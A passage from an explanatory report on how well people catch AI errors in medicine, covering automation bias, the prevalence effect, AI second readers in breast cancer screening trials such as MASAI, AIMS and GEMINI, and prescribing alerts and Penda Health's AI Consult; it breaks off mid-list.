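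The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They thought its instructions were wrong almost one time in five and still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. In Lijo's model, reviewers let errors through when they overestimate the AI. Overestimation doesn't explain these results, so giving reviewers an accurate error rate may not be enough to make them check. Students who felt the aid took over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

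### Steady reliability makes people stop watching

People also seem to check less when a machine performs consistently. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and in others it switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

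When the same researchers gave people only the system to monitor, they detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This fits the view that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. It also suggests that protected time for reviewing would help, at least over sessions of half an hour. A doctor who approves AI drafts between patients is more like the people who also had to steer and manage fuel.

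Consistency is normally desirable in medical software, and no hospital would make its AI less consistent to keep doctors alert. But a reliable AI author tends to create the conditions in which people stop checking its work.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people who examine every item miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues established it in 2005 with an experiment that Kunar (2022) described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People searched displays for a target, and they missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

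Experts are susceptible too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

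The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argued that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were reading real patients' scans.

People may miss rare targets partly out of haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "no" quickly, and that they miss fewer targets when they can correct their answers. But according to Kunar, later experiments removed these slips and people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

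As an AI author improves, its errors become rarer, which can make reviewers worse at catching them. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% of drafts to 1%, and reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured. In 1,000 drafts, reviewers would miss 16 of the older AI's 100 errors and 3 of the better AI's 10. Their catch rate drops from 84% to 70%, but far fewer errors reach the finished work. Even with no review, the better AI would leave only 10 errors, compared with the older AI's 16 after review. On these figures, the prevalence effect is a poor argument against using a better AI, but it is a stronger reason not to count on reviewers to find the few errors that remain, which could include the most dangerous ones.

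Whether reviewers catch an error depends on how rare that kind of error is, as well as on how common errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* described a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest kinds, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI that often gets small details of a letter wrong may invent an allergy only once in a thousand letters, and reviewers who are good at fixing the details could still overlook the allergy. All of these experiments used images, though, so the size of the effect could differ for reading letters.

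### Wrong advice to radiologists and doctors

The flight experiments used students, who had little reason to trust their own judgment over a computer's. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions were all right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

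AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gave the average experience of each group. The last column below is an estimate of each group's accuracy over the 40 mammograms, calculated by combining its two scores.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
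| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. By this estimate, only the most experienced group did better than copying it, and only slightly. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled the chance of a correct rating when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The least experienced were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice could send healthy women for further tests.

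These percentages compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. They also don't distinguish a small disagreement about the category from a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and did not test a real product. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but how often this happens in a clinic depends on how often the real software is wrong, and on which cases.

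Automation bias also affects doctors who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors could see the model's original recommendations, and the other half could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

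Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

Those averages cover all six cases, but three of the cases had sound advice in both groups. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

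The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the effect of wrong advice but not whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. An older experiment with 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably a ratio of odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold), while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved alone. Whether AI advice helps on balance therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages to patients also miss planted errors, as a later section describes.

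### A critic's silence can mislead too

Under the critic design, the person has at least thought about the case before the AI comments. This protects against some commission errors, but people can still assume that nothing is wrong when the AI makes no comment. Students in the flight experiment made omission errors of this kind. When the aid gave no alert, they missed 41% of events that people working without the aid almost always noticed.

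The absence of a flag is some evidence that a prescription is correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 prescriptions, 50 contained an error and the critic flagged 40 of those. It passed 865 prescriptions, of which 10 were wrong, so a prescription without a flag had a 1.2% chance of an error instead of 5%. A doctor can reasonably be a little more confident after seeing no flag. The problem starts if the doctor writes the prescription less carefully because the software will check it.

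There is some evidence that people search less thoroughly when they expect software to check after them. Du-Crow and colleagues, whose work Kunar summarised, tracked readers' eyes as they searched images. When readers knew that software would mark suspicious areas afterwards, their first search covered less of the image than when they had no software. The researchers called this a "safety net" effect.

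A modest loss of care could cancel the critic design's advantage over the author design. In the prescription example, doctors working alone get 10% of prescriptions wrong. The critic design leaves 6.1% wrong, and the author design, with an equally accurate AI, leaves 7.3%. The critic figure assumes that doctors are as careful with a critic as without one, which isn't a safe assumption. If having a critic made them careless enough to get 12.1% wrong before the critic's review, the two designs would leave the same number of errors. If they got 16.7% wrong, the hospital would do no better than with no AI.

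Software that marks images from the start carries a different risk. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, untrained readers missed many more cancers when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing. Kunar then tested whether readers did better if they searched each image before seeing any marks. Students looked at 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The marks were right for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. Students who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. So the safety net effect, if it occurred here, did less harm than showing the marks from the start.

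### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is cognitive forcing, designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people on a nutrition task. One made people decide before they saw the AI's answer, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. People followed the AI's wrong answers less often with these designs than when they were simply shown its answer and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

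Showing advice only on request can also leave a good aid unused. When Kunar let readers choose whether to see the software's marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. Making people answer first loses much of the time that an AI author saves. A doctor who has to write a prescription before seeing the AI's version has already done the work, so the AI's role is then close to that of a critic.

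Confidence displays require fewer resources. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reported Dratsch's suggestion that software could show the probability of each output. This would help a radiologist decide which suggestions to doubt, provided the software really is less confident when it is wrong. If it isn't, a high probability beside a wrong answer could make the radiologist trust that answer more. Explanations carry a similar risk. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

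Training works better when it covers the specific errors people make. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the flight task, alone or in pairs. Some learned they could verify the aid's instructions, others learned they must, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Telling students they must verify made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or giving them a partner. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

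*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* also reports that telling readers about the drawbacks of such software made them rely on it less while preserving its benefits. The Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course clearly didn't eliminate automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Some evidence also suggests that accountability reduces errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors in the first flight experiment, although that is only a correlation. A later experiment by the same researchers, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), tested the idea directly, and students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. To hold doctors accountable in this way, a hospital would have to find out how accurate each doctor's decisions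 were, which is difficult when many errors come to light months later or never. Doctors who expect blame for approving a bad draft may also change good ones to be safe.

These remedies mostly address how people treat the machine, and the prevalence effect would remain even if they treated it sensibly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to reduce the effect, including forced delays, video recording and showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Mixing in extra items with known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them did help, but the benefit depended on how closely those targets resembled the real ones. Planting wrong doses in a doctor's queue of AI drafts might therefore help the doctor spot wrong doses but not an invented allergy.

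## AI as a second reader in breast cancer screening

Some of the largest tests of AI as a critic of human work come from breast cancer screening. Many screening programmes already have a second person check the first person's reading of each mammogram, and AI can be tested in that second role. Several years of follow-up then show which women had cancer, so researchers can compare the readings with a nearly definitive answer.

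In double reading, two readers examine each mammogram. This is standard in Europe, whereas American programmes normally use one reader, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision. Some British centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Arbitration reduces recalls and misses few cancers.

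Programmes also count interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. A method that finds more cancers at screening without reducing interval cancers may mostly be finding slow-growing tumours that could have waited, so researchers want both figures.

### What an independent second reader adds

A second reader finds cancers that the first one missed, but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers examined 99,013 mammograms, recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first opinion, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which increased recalls by 21% and cancers found by 13%.

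Second readers who can see the first reader's decision tend to be partly influenced by it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. Seeing a decision not to recall made almost no difference. Many centres skip arbitration when both readers agree, so nobody questions a mistaken recall that the second reader has copied.

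The effect on cancer detection is less clear. After arbitration, centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the second reader worked independently and 0.86% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. First readers also recalled fewer women at the centres where the second reader worked independently. Hiding the first reader's decision from the second can't have caused that, so the centres differed in other ways too. In an older Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cited, screening caught 83% of cancers with independent readers and 76% without, but the programme had no arbitration.

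Software that reads a mammogram without seeing the human reader's assessment can't copy that assessment. It can still miss the same cancers as the human, which is the problem of overlapping errors described earlier, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two readings differ.

### Why computer-aided detection failed

Computer-aided detection was an early attempt to use software instead of a second radiologist to provide a second opinion. The software, which its makers intended as a critic, marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether they needed further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

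Early results from ordinary clinics were poor. Seven of 43 American facilities in one comparison adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before the change and 87.2% after it, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. They found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after, but only 156 women had cancer in the period after the change, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

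*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

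The software may even have made some radiologists worse at detecting cancer. Among the 107 who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this subgroup result. The mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without the software, and radiologists may have used it more often on difficult ones.

False alarms are a large part of the explanation. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues considered, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, but the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. This can lead to alert fatigue, where people who have seen too many unhelpful warnings start dismissing correct ones too.

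The software could also mislead radiologists by leaving a cancer unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cited an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible cancers if the software had not marked them. This is the same omission error seen in the flight experiments. The early laboratory studies that supported the software couldn't reveal either problem, because they tested whether it could mark cancers on selected mammograms, not whether radiologists would find more cancers with it in a normal day's work.

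### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that modern AI can help screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening and half standard double reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
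| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was no more than slightly worse than the standard. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. That passes the test, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant and held for invasive cancers, the kind that can spread.

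Most of that gain came from finding more cancers at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivities, these counts imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers probably would have gone undetected during the two-year follow-up. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

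The AI also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to an earlier report from the trial cited in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. This implies that nearly nine in ten women had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two.

MASAI did not test a pure critic, however. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, set out how the AI's risk score, from 1 to 10, determined what happened to each mammogram:

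- With a score of 1 to 7, one radiologist read it without seeing any AI marks.
- With a score of 8 or 9, one radiologist read it with the marks visible.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks visible.

The AI therefore decided how much checking each mammogram got, and marked those it rated riskiest before the radiologists had formed an opinion. For the 1% of women with the highest risk, it came close to being an author, because radiologists were to recall them unless the AI had made an obvious mistake. Because the trial tested all of this together, it can't show whether the benefit came from the marks, the second readings or the near-automatic recalls. It also provides little evidence about an AI that comments only after people have decided.

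The trial also had at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms. The ASCO Post quoted Jessie Gommers, first author on the final results, as saying that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

Sossavi and colleagues also pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings. When AI decided how many people would read a mammogram, programmes found about as many cancers as with standard double reading and recalled 11% fewer women. When AI replaced one of two readers, they again found about as many cancers, but the effect on recalls was uncertain, from 10% fewer to 39% more. Most of the studies were simulations based on old records. They relied on assumptions about how an arbitration panel would respond to the AI, and real panels may respond differently.

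### AIMS: what happens when people arbitrate

A British project called AIMS tested that assumption using an AI system from Google, whose employees were among the researchers. When the AI replaces the second reader, its role is close to that of a critic. The first reader's decision not to recall a woman stands if the AI's result matches it; otherwise, people decide.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. The AI would have recalled 54.1% of the women who had cancer at the time or developed it within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human readers. It also flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers. In a simulation, one human reader and the AI together detected 17.7% more cancers before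 arbitration than two human readers did.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used records from two London centres to compare the original pair of human readers with a pair made up of the first reader and the AI. Twenty-two readers, working in twos, arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arrangements. These were old cases, so the arbitration did not affect any patient's care.

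After arbitration, the arrangement with AI was non-inferior. It found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers, a difference well within chance. Most of the AI's advantage had disappeared, as the sensitivities before and after arbitration show:

| When doctors found the cancer | Two people, before → after | One person and AI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 100.0% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
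| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |

(The overall figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader recalled her.)

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Thirteen were for cancers that the original screening had found, 28 were for interval cancers and 52 were for cancers found at the next screening. Acting on the last two groups could have brought some diagnoses forward by months or years.

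Not all of the 93 were plain mistakes by the arbitrators. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue there was right about that spot. In 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have distracted the arbitrators or made the AI look unreliable. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found only one cancer in each.

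Earlier mammograms probably also contributed to the arbitrators' decisions to overrule the AI. They were available for 75% of the cancers on which the AI was overruled, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with AI. The arbitrators could see whether a suspicious area had changed since the last screening, but the AI examined only the current images. This is usually a good reason to trust the person over the software, but the comparison can mislead when a cancer grows slowly enough to look unchanged.

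The arbitrators also had little to help them judge how seriously to take a flag, because the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but didn't display a score for them. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, the second-lowest of five options. More than half complained that it was too sensitive to calcifications, which are small, often harmless deposits of calcium.

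With the AI, people did 46% fewer initial readings at both centres, even after allowing for the women whose mammograms it couldn't process. But arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall, and by 142% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the AI's recall threshold, and a threshold that worked on old images may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI alongside live screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A service that had started using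 the AI without monitoring these rates would have sent its arbitrators far more cases than it had planned for.

### GEMINI: a critic that waits its turn

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation in north-east Scotland that used AI as a critic in the strictest sense. People finished double reading and any arbitration before they saw the AI's opinion. If they had decided not to recall a woman and the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks on the screen. The senior readers could recall these women, who were real patients.

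Of 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the routine process had passed. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the AI's flags raised the total by about 10%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. Four of the 11 cases had already been through arbitration, so the AI's flags led people to reconsider cases that their colleagues had discussed and dismissed.

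This arrangement keeps the two opinions independent because the first two readers don't see the AI's marks, so they can't rely on the AI or skim the areas it leaves unmarked. The "safety net" effect might still make them less careful. GEMINI had no group without AI to test this, though its routine readers found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women than the same service had in an earlier study.

The AI raised about 122 flags for each extra cancer found. Senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags, and the extra reviews added only about 6% to the number of readings. The most common reasons for dismissing a flag were that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram (54% of dismissals) and that it looked benign (30%).

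The evidence from GEMINI suggests that readers were still examining the cases they dismissed quickly, although quick dismissals could be a sign of alert fatigue. They recalled 0.8% of the women whose review took up to 30 seconds and 31% of those whose review took two to five minutes, as one would expect if they gave suspicious cases more time. Three of the 11 cancers came from the shortest reviews.

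The conditions were favourable, however. The reviewers had at least five years' experience and had been told to recall women even for subtle changes, and a member of the research team timed them with a stopwatch. Reviewers in a short-staffed service might not stay as attentive for years.

The live version of GEMINI found more cancers but saved no work, and it increased recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues therefore simulated an arrangement in which the AI would also replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. This would still have found all 11 extra cancers and left recalls about the same as in routine screening. The number of readings would have fallen by 31% if one person reviewed each extra flag, or by 19% if three did. The simulation assumed that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that most women would have no second human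 reader, an assumption that only a live test could check.

### What happens when the AI reads first

In most of the arrangements described so far, a person judges the mammogram before the AI does or independently of it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse order in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. An AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. The second reader, always a radiologist, saw these boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add others. When the AI read first, it was the author and the radiologist checked its work.

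Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. The source of the first reading, AI or a person, was randomized, as was whether the second reader knew the source.

| | First reading alone | After the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| AI first: specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Person first: sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Person first: specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |

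The final result was better when a person read first, partly because the AI gave the second readers more false alarms. The researchers had set it to find about as many cancers as the human first readers, and at that setting it wrongly flagged many more healthy breasts.

The second readers did not simply defer to the AI. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI rather than a person. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI. These results look very different from those of the Dratsch experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. One difference is that the second readers here had a summary of this AI's accuracy and common failures before they began, so they had reason to expect false alarms.

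Their suspicion led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct AI findings of cancer, while they dismissed no correct findings by a human first reader. About 184 of the AI-first readings were of breasts with cancer, so the 13 dismissals lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points. Without them, the AI-first arrangement would have found slightly more cancers than the human-first one. In six of the 13 cases, the second reader didn't know that the AI had drawn the boxes, so prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and extra false boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing.

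Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms over large harmless calcifications, but only 21% of those over benign masses. A radiologist can often recognise a harmless calcification at a glance, whereas a benign mass may look enough like cancer that the radiologist accepts the AI's marking.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often these effects would occur in a clinic, because nearly four in ten of the women had cancer and the readers had no earlier mammograms to compare. Even after adjusting for how rare cancer is in real screening, the results imply that readers would recall 168 women per 1,000 if a person went first and 208 if the AI did, compared with about 40 in AIMS.

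Radiologists seem to behave differently when a test set contains many cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, compared with 34% when the same mammograms were read in ordinary screening. The comparison between AI-first and human-first readings is more trustworthy than the rate for either one, because the same radiologists did both.

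### Should people have followed the AI more often?

AIMS does not show that arbitrators should simply trust the AI more, because besides the 93 correct recalls, they overruled 2,307 recalls of women who did not have cancer. If they had accepted all of these recalls, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for every extra woman with cancer. Two human readers and an arbitration panel recalled between four and five healthy women for every woman with cancer. The further tests would also have missed some of the extra cancers, because the AI had marked the wrong place.

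When the original screening had missed a cancer, the arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recalls about as often as its false ones. The AI recalled about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers appeared later, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those recalls, or 76%. They overruled 74% of its recalls of women without cancer. Of the 352 women whose cancers the original screening had found, the AI recalled about 330, and the arbitrators overruled only 13 of those recalls.

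In the critic formula, this means people acted on only about a quarter of the correct flags that mattered most, well below the 60% in the prescription example. The figure is approximate because one centre arbitrated only disagreements, and it is specific to this AI and these cancers, some of which had barely begun to show. Still, it explains how an AI can look much better than a human reader when tested alone but add little once people review its flags.

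Part of the problem may be that the only options are to recall a woman or send her away. When arbitrators overruled the AI's decision to recall, about 3.9% of the women had cancer or developed it within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. That rate is too low to justify recalling all of them, but it is more than twice the average. Warren and colleagues suggested that programmes could offer some women an earlier follow-up or additional imaging, which would give the AI's warning some effect even when nobody could confirm it on the mammogram.

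Better flags would also help. An AI that compared each mammogram with earlier ones could avoid many of the false alarms that readers in GEMINI dismissed. Warren and colleagues also proposed showing the AI's confidence in each marked area and the type of abnormality detected. Today's systems already raise far fewer false alarms than computer-aided detection did. Google's AI averaged 0.12 false marks per mammogram in women without cancer, while the older software averaged 1.59 per case in a British study. Yet 93% of the cases that reached arbitration in AIMS did not involve cancer.

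Human oversight in AIMS and GEMINI was real. Experienced people examined the AI's flags and could explain why they rejected most of them, but they could not know at the time which rejections were mistakes. A mistake becomes clear only when the woman develops cancer, perhaps years later, and readers who never hear about it cannot learn from it. Warren and colleagues recommended giving readers this feedback. In GEMINI, the senior readers dismissed the AI's flags for 1,290 women, and the three-year count of interval cancers among them is not yet available.

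## AI that warns clinicians about their own decisions

Senior readers in GEMINI had to review many false alarms to find each extra cancer. Doctors have had a similar problem for decades with prescribing software, which checks orders for allergies, risky drug combinations and unsuitable doses. They override most of its warnings. A language model that reads the patient's whole record might give better warnings. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested this idea in two studies covering nearly 50,000 visits.

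### How often doctors override warnings

Unhelpful prescribing alerts can lead to alert fatigue, just as false marks on mammograms can. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts that appear whenever an order matches a fixed rule. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. In the studies that checked overrides against patients' records and guidelines, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

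| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Two drugs that interact | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors were usually right to override allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction, but their overrides of kidney alerts are more worrying. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%), and reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If that sample was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 2,270 alerts. Even if all 899 alerts they accepted were correct, they acted on only about 28% of the correct alerts, less than half the 60% assumed in the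 prescription example.

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The reasons they gave most often were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Doctors who did so were following the software's advice, but some may have picked a reason just to close the window.

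The two main theories of alert fatigue are that clinicians get too many warnings to sort the useful from the useless, and that they stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both theories with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their response to six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline, although the second theory predicts that it would.

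The clinicians in the study accepted fewer than 1% of their drug alerts. The study suggests that removing useless warnings would help more than redesigning them, but it was observational, so the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

### How AI Consult works

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers an AI tool, AI Consult, that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that the officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

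The clinicians also acted on some bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from that period. In 62% of the visits, the clinicians left their notes unchanged after the AI's comments. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. By comparison, in 118 visits the clinicians' changes fully removed a risk in their original notes.

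Penda's own audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, a random sample of that size would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing none. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counted as harmful.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs unasked:

1. The clinical officer fills in part of the patient's record, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another field.
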